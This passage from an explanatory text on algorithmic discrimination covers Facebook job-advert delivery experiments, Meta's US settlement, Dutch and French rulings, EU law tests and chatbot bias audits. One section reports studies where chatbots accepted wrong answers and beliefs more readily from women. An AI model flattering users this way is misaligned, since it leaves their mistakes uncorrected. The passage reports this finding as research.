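| Delivery driver | Domino's (2% of drivers) | Instacart (over 50% of drivers) |
| Software engineer | Nvidia (19% of all staff) | Netflix (35% of technical staff) |
| Sales associate | Leith Automotive (17.9% across car dealers) | Reeds Jewelers (62% across jewellery shops) |

If Facebook considered only qualifications, both adverts in a pair should have reached the same share of women. The researchers ran each pair on Facebook and LinkedIn in February 2021, three times per platform with different audiences, and asked for conversions. They judged the difference by the statistic

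Z = (s₁ − s₂) / √[s(1 − s)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)],

where s₁ and s₂ are the shares of women among those who saw each advert, s is the share for both adverts combined, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of views. If the true shares were equal, Z would lie beyond 1.96 in either direction only 5% of the time. In one LinkedIn trial, women accounted for 232 of 426 views of the Instacart advert (54.5%) and 233 of 474 views of the Domino's advert (49.2%). That gives Z = 1.6, so the gap could easily be chance.

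On Facebook, all nine trials showed a significant difference, always in line with the sex makeup of the existing workforce. On LinkedIn, only one of nine did, narrowly and in the opposite direction from what the researchers expected. The LinkedIn figures are less complete because the site hides viewers' locations in places with very few viewers, and the researchers needed locations to infer sex. Even so, the contrast suggests that a large platform can deliver job adverts without reproducing the sex ratio of the employer's staff.

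The same team also tested who was responsible, since a platform asked for clicks can say that it merely carried out the employer's request. When the researchers asked Facebook for reach instead, the differences shrank but remained significant in seven of nine trials. In 2024 they adapted the method to race and education, and found that Meta showed adverts for certain for-profit colleges to relatively more Black users than it did adverts for public universities.

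Pairing the jobs controls for differences in skill but not in interest. Women may respond more often to adverts for Instacart than for Domino's, in which case a system that looks for likely applicants will favour them for the Instacart job but not the Domino's one. That might be good for the employer and for most users, but a woman who would have liked to deliver pizzas loses out if she misses the vacancy because other women did not click. Her situation resembles that of the Finnish applicant who complained that a lender had judged him by other people's behaviour. The legal exception is for qualifications and does not obviously extend to a group's average interest. But Imana and colleagues concede that it is unclear whether the American ban on discriminatory job advertising covers platforms. Platforms can also invoke Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which shields them from liability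 for what others publish on their sites.

### The American settlement

The US government's case against Meta concerned housing adverts, which the Fair Housing Act covers. In its complaint of 21 June 2022, the government alleged that Meta's delivery algorithms relied partly on protected characteristics, and a court approved a settlement six days later. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's summary of the case, Meta paid a civil penalty of $115,054, the maximum under the act. It also gave up a tool that found users who resembled an advertiser's existing customers, and agreed to build what it calls the Variance Reduction System. According to Meta's own account, *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (Austin, 2023), the company voluntarily extended the system to job and credit adverts in the United States in October 2023.

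The system compares the people who see an advert with those who could have seen it. For each group g,

variance = ½ Σ |eligible ratio(g) − delivery ratio(g)|.

The delivery ratio is the group's share of the advert's impressions, meaning the times it appeared on a screen. The eligible ratio is the group's share of all the advert impressions that the target audience received from any advertiser in the previous 30 days. In the invented example above, men made up half of the audience and 70% of the viewers. If both sexes normally saw equal numbers of adverts, the variance would be ½(0.2 + 0.2) = 0.2, meaning that a fifth of the impressions would have to move from men to women. When the variance is too high, a further model, which is not given anyone's sex or race, raises or lowers the bids for particular users. To measure the variance, Meta takes sex from users' profiles and estimates race from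 surnames and ZIP codes.

*Justice Department and Meta Platforms Inc. Reach Key Agreement* (U.S. Department of Justice, 2023) describes the targets the parties set for housing adverts. By the end of 2023, the variance had to be at most 10 percentage points by sex for 91.7% of adverts and by estimated race for 81%. Guidehouse, a consultancy, checked compliance by recalculating the results, and its figures for May to August 2024 matched Meta's exactly. The check could catch arithmetic errors, but Guidehouse relied on Meta's totals and ran no adverts of its own.

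Imana, Shen and colleagues bought 36 pairs of identical adverts and labelled one of each pair as housing, which switches the system on. Variance by race exceeded 10 points in all 18 pairs without the system and in none with it. Variance by sex was already below 5 points in 15 of 18 pairs without the system, so there was little to correct. They had to estimate the eligible ratio from the adjusted adverts, which may make those adverts look closer to the target than they are. The change in audience is visible without that estimate, though. The audience for a hair product advert was 60–65% Black without the system and 43–44% Black with it.

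The system worked much less well when the researchers declared the hair advert to be a job advert. Its viewers were still 55–60% Black, and the variance stayed above 10 points. The researchers tested only one product with three audiences, and the advert was not actually for a job. Still, the settlement's targets never covered job adverts, and Meta has not published any targets of its own for them.

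With the system on, adverts reached 9.8% fewer people on average, and the cost per thousand people rose by 12%. In four of six comparisons for the hair advert, both groups saw less of it, an effect known as levelling down. Imana and colleagues tried splitting the advertiser's budget instead, and reached more people in every group at lower cost. The extra cost therefore comes from how Meta designed the system and is not necessary for a balanced audience.

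Meta could meet the targets and still deliver adverts unevenly. The targets count impressions, so an advert that a hundred men see once each and one woman sees a hundred times has no variance by sex. They also give an advert with few impressions the same weight as one with many. Using data on American political adverts, the researchers calculated that the 19% of adverts exempt from the 10-point limit by race could account for 79% of all impressions, if Meta picked the adverts with the most impressions. They did not show that Meta had done so. Ebadolahi (2025), in *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery*, adds that the system does not address disability, national origin or combinations of traits.

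A U.S. Department of Justice letter to the court set 27 June 2026 as the end of the settlement, so the agreed term of court oversight has now expired. The system was always voluntary for job adverts.

### Decisions in the Netherlands and France

The European cases began with an experiment by Global Witness, a British campaign group. Berty Bannor, a lawyer for the Dutch women's rights organisation Bureau Clara Wichmann, describes it in Anadolu Ajansı's *Meta'nın iş ilanı algoritmasındaki ayrımcılık Hollanda'da tescillendi* (2026). The group took real vacancies from the job site Indeed and paid to advertise them on Facebook with neutral wording and pictures. Facebook showed the adverts selectively by sex.

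The two organisations complained to the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, which decided on 18 February 2025 that Meta's Irish subsidiary had indirectly discriminated by sex in showing job adverts to Dutch users. Prakken d'Oliveira, a Dutch law firm, explains that the institute applied national equal treatment law, which builds on EU law. Dotto (2025) reports in *Facebook enables gender discrimination in job ads, European human rights body rules* that the institute found Facebook mainly showed "typically female professions" to women. The institute held that Meta should have monitored and adjusted the algorithm.

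The institute had taken a similar view in 2023 of Breeze, a Dutch dating app whose operators suspected that their matching algorithm disadvantaged dark-skinned users. De Jonge and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2025) report in *Digital Discrimination in Dating Apps and the Dutch Breeze case* that the institute found the suspicion justified and required Breeze to prevent the discrimination. Under both decisions, the company that runs the algorithm must look for such disadvantages and correct them, even if it did not intend them.

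France's Défenseur des droits, an independent rights watchdog, reached the same conclusion about Facebook on 10 October 2025. Global Witness brought the case with two French groups, Fondation des Femmes and Femmes Ingénieures, according to Digital Watch's *Meta rejects French ruling over gender bias in Facebook job ads*. The watchdog recommended that Meta make its job adverts non-discriminatory. Meta rejected the ruling on 4 November, according to Reuters' *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm* (2025). Meta publicly stresses, as a safeguard, that advertisers in the United States, Canada and certain European countries cannot target job adverts by age or sex. This is a weak answer, because the skew in the experiments arose after researchers had placed adverts without targeting either sex. Neither the Dutch nor the French body can force Meta to comply. A claimant who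 wants an enforceable order has to go to court, where the bodies' decisions may serve as evidence.

### The European test for indirect discrimination

Both bodies classed the practice as indirect discrimination, but the French wording, as translated in HRD's *Regulator rules that Facebook's job ads algorithm is discriminatory*, is that Facebook's system treats users "differently because of their gender", which sounds like direct discrimination. The distinction matters because EU law allows almost no justification for direct sex discrimination in access to work, while a company can try to justify an indirect disadvantage. If Meta's model used each user's recorded sex to predict clicks, the case would look much more like Svea's credit score. A claimant who alleges indirect discrimination does not have to prove what goes into the model.

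The European test applies to an apparently neutral practice, here the ranking of adverts by bid and predicted response. A claimant must show that the practice puts one group at a particular disadvantage compared with another. The company must then show that the practice serves a legitimate aim and is proportionate, meaning that it is suitable for that aim and goes no further than necessary.

EU law does not fix how large the disadvantage must be. In *Seymour-Smith* (1999), the Court of Justice considered a British rule under which employees could claim unfair dismissal only after two years in a job. When the rule came in, 77.4% of men and 68.9% of women met the condition. The court said this gap appeared too small, but added that a smaller gap that persisted for years might be enough. In *CHEZ* (2015), a case about ethnic origin, it held that a particular disadvantage need not be especially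 serious.

The comparison group is also open to argument. For a single vacancy, one can compare the men and women whom the employer wanted to reach. Across all vacancies, both sexes may see the same number of jobs, because women see fewer adverts for mechanics but more for receptionists. Meta could then argue that nobody is worse off. A reasonable reply is that equal numbers do not make up for a narrower choice, particularly if the jobs differ in pay, and that men also lose out when Facebook does not show them childcare vacancies. The Dutch institute's concern about stereotypes fits this reply.

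*CHEZ* also illustrates the later steps of the test. An electricity company had hung the meters in a mainly Roma district of a Bulgarian town six or seven metres up, instead of the 1.7 metres used elsewhere. The company said people tampered with them. The court accepted preventing fraud and danger as legitimate aims. But it told the Bulgarian court to consider whether the company could have achieved them by milder means, and whether the harm was excessive, since the practice stigmatised a whole district and kept residents from reading their own meters.

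Showing people adverts they are likely to want is presumably a legitimate aim for Meta. It is harder to establish that the differences are necessary to achieve it, because Meta was already running a system in the United States that narrowed them, and LinkedIn's results suggest that a job platform can operate without large ones. Meta's best argument is the cost of correcting the differences, but the experiment with split budgets weakens it.

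### Can the test be automated?

Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell argued in *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* (2021) that engineers cannot turn this test into code without changing it. Judges decide case by case which groups to compare, how large a gap counts and what evidence is enough, and they have often relied on common sense rather than statistics. The three authors think this flexibility is mostly a strength, because it lets judges consider unforeseen circumstances. But this approach depends on people noticing that others are treated better, and users of a personalised feed cannot see what other users are shown. Algorithms can also disadvantage groups in ways that common sense would not suggest.

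They therefore proposed that companies routinely calculate one statistic, conditional demographic disparity, and leave its interpretation to the courts. For women and a job advert, the unconditional version is

DD = (women's share of those who did not see the advert) − (women's share of those who did).

A positive figure means that women are over-represented among those who missed out. The conditional version makes the same comparison separately among people who are alike in some legitimate respect. To get a single figure, Amazon's software for testing models, SageMaker Clarify, averages the results, weighting each subgroup i by its number of people nᵢ out of the total n:

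CDD = Σ (nᵢ/n) × DDᵢ.

In an invented example, a haulage firm wants to reach 500 men and 500 women, and a lorry licence is a real advantage for the job.

| Licence | Men who saw the advert | Women who saw it | Men who did not | Women who did not | DD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 160 | 40 | 140 | 60 | 30% − 20% = 10 points |
| No | 40 | 60 | 160 | 340 | 68% − 60% = 8 points |
| Everyone | 200 | 100 | 300 | 400 | 57.1% − 33.3% = 23.8 points |

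Much of the overall gap arises because more men hold a licence. The conditional figure, the gap that remains after accounting for this, is 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 8 = 8.8 points. A court could ask why women were less likely to see the advert than men with the same licence status.

The figure depends heavily on which conditions count as legitimate. If Meta were allowed to compare only users with the same predicted response, the disparity might nearly vanish whatever the algorithm did, because the predicted response largely determines who sees the advert. In a 2023 paper on algorithmic unfairness and EU law, Hilde Weerts and colleagues observe more generally that measures of fairness contain moral assumptions that often remain unstated. Wachter and her colleagues could agree, since they want a court to choose the conditions, but a company that monitors its adverts has to choose them long before a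 court does.

Averaging can also hide problems. If, among the people who missed out, women were over-represented by ten points in one half of the audience and under-represented by ten points in the other, the average would be zero.

The measure also depends on the relative size of the groups. In the example, 40% of men and 20% of women saw the advert. If those percentages stayed the same but the audience were 900 men and 100 women, the unconditional disparity would fall from 23.8 points to 7.6, although each woman would be as badly off as before. A court that routinely applied a threshold of, say, ten points would overlook disadvantages to small minorities. It would be safer to report each group's chance of seeing the advert alongside the disparity.

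The American settlement made a statistic the rule. This gave Meta a definite target, which the European test does not, and housing adverts became more balanced. But the settlement did not cover anything the formula left unmeasured, including how many different people saw an advert. A company that has to monitor millions of adverts cannot avoid using some fixed measure. Wachter and her colleagues mainly argue against treating a good result on that measure as proof of legality.

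### Groups that only an algorithm recognises

All these tests require someone to name a group first, but a delivery model can exclude groups that nobody has named. It can learn that people who use a certain browser, keep dogs or scroll late at night rarely click on job adverts, and stop showing them vacancies. The law on indirect discrimination can apply if such a group consists mainly of women or of people of one ethnic origin. Otherwise, European equality law generally does not protect its members, because the main directives cover only listed characteristics.

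In *The Theory of Artificial Immutability* (2022), Wachter argues that the law should also protect groups created by algorithms. The law has often protected traits that people cannot change or should not have to change. Wachter argues that membership of an algorithmic group can be similarly hard to change, because people do not know that they belong to the group or what put them there, and so cannot leave it. They may also be unable to find others in the same position, since the group may have no name and may change when the model is retrained.

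Deciding which combinations of inputs the law should protect is difficult, because every prediction disadvantages people with some combination, and protecting them all would forbid prediction. Many philosophers would add that late-night scrolling is not a socially salient trait. A critic can answer that it starts to become salient if most employers advertise through the same few platforms, because a single model's prediction can then affect which adverts a person sees from many employers. A narrower remedy would be to require platforms to let users see all the vacancies whose audience includes them, so that nobody would have to prove which group the algorithm had put them in.

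## Chatbots: answers that change with who seems to be asking

Someone who asks a chatbot for advice cannot tell what answer another person would have got to the same question. People shown job adverts on Facebook are in the same position, but people also ask chatbots what salary to demand, whether to see a doctor and what their legal rights are. If the answers are slightly worse for one group, hardly anyone in that group will notice.

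### How a chatbot picks up a user's identity

A language model, the program behind a chatbot, writes one word or part of a word at a time. At each step it calculates how probable every possible next word is, given all the text so far, and picks one at random according to those probabilities. The text so far includes the user's question, the operator's instructions, the earlier conversation and any stored notes about the user. A name, a dialect or a stated age anywhere in that text can change the probabilities.

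The model learned these probabilities from vast amounts of writing, much of it from the web, in which some topics turn up more often near women's names and others near men's. A simplified formula shows how a name can then affect advice:

P(advice | name) = P(advice | woman) × P(woman | name) + P(advice | man) × P(man | name).

Suppose that 30% of the career advice to women in the training text mentions flexible hours, compared with 10% of the advice to men. If 95% of people with a particular name are women, the model would mention flexible hours in 0.95 × 30% + 0.05 × 10% = 29% of its answers for that name. If 95% are men, it would mention them in 11%. A real model does not go through these steps separately, but learning to predict text accurately pushes it towards much the same result.

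OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, found such associations in an early version of one of its models. In *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2024) asked this version "What is 44:4". When the user's name was Melissa, the answer described a ratio of adults to infants, and when it was Anthony, the answer was about chromosomes and genetic algorithms. The model then went through reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards the kinds of answer the developers prefer. The finished model's answer to both users was that 44 divided by 4 is 11.

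Many assistants also keep notes from one conversation to the next. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,050 such notes from 80 ChatGPT users, who had requested their data under EU law and donated it. ChatGPT had made 96% of the notes without being asked. Notes for 54% of the users contained sensitive information, most often about health, although OpenAI's policy was not to store such information unless the user asked. The 54% is approximate because a language model classified the notes, and its labels matched those of human annotators only 74% of the time.

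Some of the notes an assistant keeps about a user may be wrong. Kaneko, Arai and Baldwin (2026), in *Disclosure Begets Disclosure*, simulated users who talked over many sessions to an assistant with a memory. The assistant's replies often assumed that an earlier guess about the user was true, the simulated user did not correct it, and the guess was recorded as a fact. When the researchers told the assistant not to state or presuppose personal attributes, the record revealed about as much as it did without memory, and the answers kept most of the improvement that came from memory.

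### Helpful adaptation and worse service

Adapting answers to the user is often helpful. A beginner needs a simpler explanation than an engineer, and a vegetarian does not want a recipe for steak. Eloundou and colleagues were mainly concerned with differences that make an answer worse, for instance less accurate, or that perpetuate a harmful stereotype, as when a chatbot advises Mary to become a nurse and John a doctor. *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction* (2026), an audit of career advice from GPT-4 and LLaMA, found that neither model refused one group more often than another, but that the answers differed between groups in aspects of tone such as politeness and hedging.

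A chatbot can also serve some users worse by agreeing with them too readily, which leaves their mistakes uncorrected. In *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias* (Sorokovikova, Eremenko and colleagues, 2025), users gave an answer to an exam question and asked whether it was right. Wherever the difference between the sexes was statistically significant, the model more often accepted answers, including wrong ones, from users who called themselves female. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026), an audit of companion chatbots, reports that GPT-4.1 agreed with beliefs expressed by women more often than with those expressed by men, by 19 percentage points, though the comparison was exploratory and some of the groups were small.

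One way to judge an adapted answer is to ask where the chatbot got its information about the user. A chatbot has a reason to bring up childcare if a user mentions having two small children, but not if it knows only that the user is called Emily. Guesses that are usually right are harder to judge. Eloundou and colleagues found that a model might recommend an Asian restaurant to someone with an Asian-sounding name. Some users would like the suggestion and others would find it insulting, but a poor restaurant recommendation does little harm. A wrong guess about how much someone cares about money can do much more harm, and the chatbot could avoid it by asking the user.

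### Swapping a name

Most tests of chatbots change one trait, keep the rest of the prompt the same and compare the answers. Social scientists used this method long before chatbots existed. In a 2004 experiment, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent employers fictitious job applications, and those with white-sounding names got 50% more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names.

A chatbot can give different answers even when the prompt and name stay the same, which complicates comparisons between names. One real user asked for projects for "ECE", which can mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. Suppose ChatGPT suggests engineering projects 60% of the time for John and 40% of the time for Mary. If we take one answer for each name, 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of the pairs give engineering to John and education to Mary, which looks like a stereotype. But 0.4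 × 0.4 = 16% of the pairs do the reverse. Subtracting these gives a net rate of 20%, which equals the difference between 60% and 40%. If both names got engineering half the time, a quarter of the pairs would still look stereotyped, but the net rate would be zero.

Eloundou and colleagues measured this net rate for six OpenAI models. They took the opening messages of real ChatGPT conversations and generated new answers to each, changing only the stored name of the user. A language model compared the answers, and human raters checked a sample. They found no significant difference in accuracy or clarity by sex or race. Harmful gender stereotypes appeared at a net rate below 0.1% across random English prompts. On requests to write a story, the rate was above 2% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest of the models they name, and below 1% for the others. On the tasks where they compared models before and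 after reinforcement learning, the models showed 3 to 12 times as much bias before it.

These results suggest that the name alone made little difference to most ChatGPT users in 2024. But the average includes many requests that leave little room for a stereotype, such as sums and debugging. The figures on race are less certain because the model's ratings matched human ratings less closely. Outsiders cannot repeat the analysis because the conversations are private. A user's name is also only one sign of who they are, along with what they ask about and how they write.

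### Swapping a dialect

In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) tested how a person's dialect affects the traits a language model associates with them. They used tweets in African American English, a dialect that many Black Americans speak, and versions of the same tweets in standard American English. One tweet begins "I be so happy when I wake up", and its standard version begins "I am so happy when I wake up". They put each text into a prompt that did not mention race, such as "a person who says … tends to be", and measured the probability the model assigned to continuations like "intelligent" and "lazy".

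The study tested twelve models, the newest of them a 2023 version of GPT-4. The models matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs than speakers of standard English. In hypothetical trials where the defendant's text was the only evidence, they convicted 68.7% of the time when the text was in African American English and 62.1% when it was in standard English. When the prompt said that the defendant had committed murder, they chose the death penalty 27.7% of the time for African American English and 22.8% for standard English. Texts in other dialects and texts with errors did not produce the same pattern, so a general bias against non-standard English does not explain it.

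Courts do not decide cases on a single tweet, and results from 2023 models are weak evidence about today's. The finding about training may be more durable. When asked directly about African Americans, GPT-3.5 gave much more favourable descriptions than its predecessor GPT-3, which had not been trained on human feedback, but the associations with the dialect hardly changed. Hofmann and colleagues explain that developers filter out open racism and train against it, but the usual training examples do not teach a model to treat two dialects equally. This may also be why OpenAI had more success with names, which researchers have long used to test for bias.

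### Advice on pay

Sorokovikova and colleagues asked four models what salary to request for a job in Denver in 2024. The user began with a statement such as "I am a Hispanic person", and the model had to reply with a single figure. The researchers asked each question 30 times, covering junior and senior posts in five fields. They compared the sexes, four ethnic groups, and expatriates, migrants and refugees. Of 400 comparisons, 111 showed a significant difference; at the usual 5% threshold, chance would produce about 20. Women often got lower figures than men, and refugees mostly got lower figures than expatriates. When the researchers combined traits, a "male Asian expatriate" got significantly higher figures than a "female Hispanic refugee" in 35 of 40 comparisons.

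On exam questions, by contrast, the identity the researchers assigned to the model made almost no difference, and only 5 of 720 comparisons were significant. An exam question has one right answer, which is the same in the training text whoever is asking, whereas a salary has no single right figure, so associations with the person have more room to influence it.

More recent models still give different advice. Born, Curhan and Bowles (2026), in *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles*, sent 80,000 queries to four models about job candidates who differed only in their first names and pronouns. All four recommended higher salaries for men:

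| Model | How much more for men |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | $15,915 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | $1,594 |
| All four models, including GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash | $5,820 on average |

Because the gaps vary so much, Born and colleagues put little weight on the average. Even a small gap can add up if an employer accepts the figure. With annual rises of 3%, a $5,000 difference in starting pay comes to about $57,000 over ten years.

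The researchers also asked the models to rank 25 things to negotiate for. The odds of remote work being ranked higher were 2.32 times as high for women as for men. The ratio was 2.26 for parental leave and 0.61 for company shares. In an earlier round with open questions, 80% of mentions of childcare support were in advice to women. The prompts contained nothing about children or preferences. The rankings closely matched the views of 500 American adults on which benefits suit a caregiver and which suit a breadwinner.

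Born and colleagues argue that even if more women than men want flexible hours, applying that average to a woman who has said nothing about her own wishes is statistical discrimination. The Finnish tribunal made a similar criticism of Svea's credit score. But Svea refused its applicant a loan, whereas a job candidate can ignore a chatbot's advice. Born and colleagues did not test whether people follow the advice, but some effect is likely, because other research they cite found that people's expectations before a negotiation influenced the result.

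The defence also does not cover the salary figures. Women may care more than men about working from home, but that does not mean they want to ask for less money for the same job.

### Emergency patients who differ only in their description

Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025) describes a test by Mahmud Omar and colleagues, published in *Nature Medicine*. They gave nine language models 1,000 emergency cases, each in 32 versions with the same clinical details but different social descriptions of the patient. According to TechTarget, half the cases were real and half synthetic, and one of the 32 versions was a control. The models produced more than 1.7 million recommendations on questions such as how urgent the case was and which tests to order.

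The models recommended advanced scans such as CT and MRI more often for high-income patients, and more often advised no further tests for low-income patients. The review *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* adds that they sent Black, homeless and LGBTQIA+ patients more often to urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessments. It reports that they sent LGBTQIA+ patients for mental health assessments about six to seven times more often.

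Extra care can harm patients, since invasive procedures carry risks and an unnecessary psychiatric assessment can be humiliating. Some of the differences might be justified. For example, a doctor may sensibly keep a homeless patient in hospital longer because he has nowhere else to recover. But the review reports that neither clinical reasoning nor guidelines supported the differences, and it is hard to see how income could affect whether a patient needs a scan. In practice, a doctor would read the recommendation before acting on it, and the experiment does not show how often she would correct it.

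### What these tests leave out

The result of a swap can depend on which cue reveals the trait to the model. Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026), in *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, compared names, direct statements and earlier conversations across seven models and more than ten million answers. In their opening example, a model answers "yes" to a health question when it has no information about the user. Given a name, it says yes only to men. Given the statement "I am" followed by a gender, it says no to everyone, and given an earlier conversation, it says yes to everyone. In this example, a researcher would find a bias against women when using only names, but not when using only conversations.

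Weeber and colleagues found that very explicit cues generally produced larger differences. Sorokovikova's test, in which users announce their sex or origin, may therefore overstate the differences most people experience. This objection applies less to Born's results, because the second test used only names and pronouns.

Sorokovikova and colleagues had to state details about the user in their test, and they worry that a chatbot with a memory will already have them stored. Neither they nor Born and colleagues gave the models a real user's memory. Most researchers query models through a programming interface, with no history. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) cites earlier work in which the same prompts got different answers through such an interface than in real people's ChatGPT or Gemini sessions. A better test would take a real user's stored notes,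 change one trait throughout, and compare the answers over many conversations.

### Counterfactual fairness

Even a perfect swap of names answers only a narrow question, namely whether the model reacts to the name. In *Counterfactual Fairness* (2017), the computer scientists Matt Kusner, Joshua Loftus, Chris Russell and Ricardo Silva proposed a more demanding standard. A system is counterfactually fair to a person if its output would have been the same had that person belonged to another group, with everything that follows from membership changed as well. In symbols,

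P(Ŷ(A←a) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ(A←a′) = y | X = x, A = a).

A is the protected characteristic, X is all the other information the system has about the person, and Ŷ is the output. The arrow means that we set A to a given value and let all its effects follow, while holding fixed the person's background factors that do not depend on A.

Suppose a woman tells a chatbot that she earns £45,000 and asks what salary to request in her next job. The chatbot advises asking for 10% more than she earns now, which is £49,500. If we change her name to a man's, the answer stays the same, so the chatbot passes the swap test. But suppose her employer has underpaid women, and as a man she would have earned £50,000. By the same rule, the chatbot would have advised her to ask for £55,000, so it is not counterfactually fair. It passes on the employer's discrimination even though it does not react to her sex.

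Applying the standard requires a model of how the characteristic affects people's lives, to work out what would have been different. The legal scholar Issa Kohler-Hausmann and the philosopher Lily Hu object that this treats race or sex as separate from the social circumstances it is supposed to cause. In their view, being Black in the United States consists partly of how people and institutions treat you, where your family could live and what others associate with your name. Without these things, a person would not be Black in the sense that matters to discrimination. But a comparison that includes them changes the person's whole social position, and it is then unclear what the comparison isolates.

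A more practical version of this objection is that a name also suggests age, class and religion, so a chatbot that answers Emily and Lakisha differently may be reacting to any of these. Researchers can reduce but not remove this problem by using many names for each group, as Born and colleagues did.

The philosophical objection is stronger against counterfactual fairness than against the simple swap. We don't need a theory of race to establish that a chatbot recommended less money when the name in the prompt changed, and that fact may be enough for a complaint. Kohler-Hausmann and Hu could accept this and still argue that the test does not explain why the difference is wrong. To explain that, we need to know what the name means to people and what they are owed, which we cannot learn by comparing outputs.

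### Removing selected effects from generated text

In *Causally Fair Generation with Large Language Models*, Okanović, Hoefler and Plečko (2026) try to remove some effects of a characteristic such as sex and keep others. In their example, an analyst needs invented applicants to test an employment service. She asks a language model for a story about a 40-year-old woman, including her education, employment and salary. The analyst does not want sex to affect employment or salary directly, but she accepts differences that arise through education.

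The method splits the gap between two groups into parts:

total gap = direct effect − indirect effect − spurious effect.

The indirect effect works through an intermediate factor, here education. The spurious effect comes from background differences, for instance if the men in the data are older. These two effects have minus signs because the researchers define them for a change in the opposite direction. Suppose men earn £8,000 more than women on average, of which £4,000 is direct, £3,000 comes through education and £1,000 reflects age. The direct effect, measured from women to men, is £4,000. The other two, measured from men to women, are −£3,000 and −£1,000. Subtracting these two negative effects gives 4,000 + 3,000 + 1,000 = £8,000. Removing only the direct effect leaves a gap of £4,000.

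The system works in five steps:

1. It identifies the attributes that the request mentions.
2. It estimates from survey data how those attributes occur together in the population.
3. It obtains a diagram of which attributes affect which, from a library or from a language model.
4. The analyst chooses which effects to remove, and the system adjusts the data accordingly.
5. It draws an applicant's attributes from the adjusted data and tells the language model to write a story around them.

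Okanović and colleagues tested this with four language models on three American surveys and one artificial population. When they removed all the effects, no statistically detectable gap remained in any of 20 comparisons. When they allowed effects that operate through education, part of the gap remained, as intended.

This success owes a lot to the last step, in which the language model only writes up a salary that the statistical model has already decided. The language model's own associations therefore cannot influence the number. They can still affect the rest of the story, which the researchers warn may contain stereotypes. The method also needs good population data and a believable diagram, so it is better suited to producing invented records than to advising a real person, for whom no survey lists the right advice. The analyst must decide whether salary differences that arise through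 education are acceptable, which is disputable if girls had worse schools. Kohler-Hausmann and Hu would also question the diagram itself, because it treats sex and education as separate items.

### When the answer should differ

A chatbot that never distinguished between groups would pass every swap test but get some questions wrong. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) define "difference awareness" in *Fairness through Difference Awareness* as a model's ability to recognise differences between groups where they matter. They reviewed 37 fairness tests for language models and found that 32 rewarded models for ignoring groups.

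Their own test has 16,000 multiple-choice questions. The right answer distinguishes between two groups in half of them and treats the groups alike in the other half. Some questions are about facts, such as which group is overrepresented in an occupation. Others are about values, such as whether a Lakota tribal member or a white American should avoid wearing a war bonnet to a costume party.

One of the legal questions is about a clothing shop that forbids employees to wear anything on their heads. The model must choose which headpiece the shop may refuse to allow at an interview, a baseball cap or a hijab. American employers must reasonably accommodate religious practice, so the correct answer is the cap. A model that has learned to treat everyone identically may instead choose the option that neither headpiece requires accommodation. A woman who relied on that answer might take off her hijab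 or withdraw her application, even though the law protects her.

Wang and colleagues calculate two scores. DiffAware is the share of the questions requiring a distinction on which the model picks the right group. CtxtAware is calculated as

CtxtAware = A / (A + D),

where A is the number of those correct distinctions and D is the number of times the model distinguishes between groups that it should treat alike. The table shows three invented models, each with 1,000 questions of both types.

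| Model | Correct distinctions (A) | Wrongly distinguishes (D) | DiffAware | CtxtAware | Correct when groups should be treated alike |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 600 | 200 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 80% |
| Told to avoid bias | 300 | 50 | 0.30 | 0.86 | 95% |
| Always answers "no difference" | 0 | 0 | 0 | undefined | 100% |

The last column resembles the older fairness tests, on which the model that ignores the question gets full marks. Among real models, GPT-4o and Gemma-2 9b also scored close to 1 on two popular fairness tests but seldom above 0.75 on the new scores. When Wang and colleagues added instructions to avoid bias, DiffAware fell in nearly every case. Models that had correctly said that women were overrepresented in an occupation now said that neither sex was. Encouraging models to notice differences raised DiffAware but lowered CtxtAware.

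Not everyone will agree with the answers scored as correct. One set of questions asks whether there should be a greater effort to recruit Black Americans into certain occupations, and "yes" is correct where they are underrepresented. Many Americans disagree, and a model that answers "no" has not necessarily failed to detect a difference between groups. Wang and colleagues advise people to choose the question sets whose values they share and not to average across all eight. Results on the factual and legal questions are more persuasive evidence of the problem.

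Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, suspect that models can often recognise the relevant differences but default to equal treatment because it is the easier rule. They had each model first decide whether the situation called for a distinction, and then answer. This method produced the best DiffAware score in 28 of 40 combinations of ten models, including the recent GPT-5.6-Luna, and four sets of questions about values. The result supports their explanation, but the first step also prompts the model to consider that a distinction may be appropriate, which could raise the score by itself. Even supplying the correct first decision did not always improve the final answer.

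Wang and colleagues left medical differences out of their test, but a blood test gives a simple example of one. The World Health Organization usually defines anaemia as haemoglobin below 130 grams per litre in men and below 120 in women who are not pregnant. A result of 125 is therefore low for a man and normal for a woman. A chatbot that used 125 as the threshold for everyone would miss anaemia in men with results from 125 to 129 and wrongly report it in women with results from 120 to 124.

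This does not justify guessing a user's sex from a name. If somebody called Robin asks about a result of 125, the chatbot can give both thresholds or ask which applies. It can also explain the rule on religious dress to everyone who asks about headwear at work, whatever their names suggest about their religion. The answer should then change if the question is about a hijab instead of a cap, or a woman's blood sample instead of a man's, but not if only the user's name changes.

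## A hospital risk score that predicted cost in place of illness

Many American hospitals and insurers run "high-risk care management" programmes for patients with complicated illnesses. The programmes provide dedicated nurses and extra primary care appointments to keep problems such as diabetes from becoming emergencies. Because this care is expensive, hospitals use software that scores every patient to decide whom to consider for it. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people in the United States each year.

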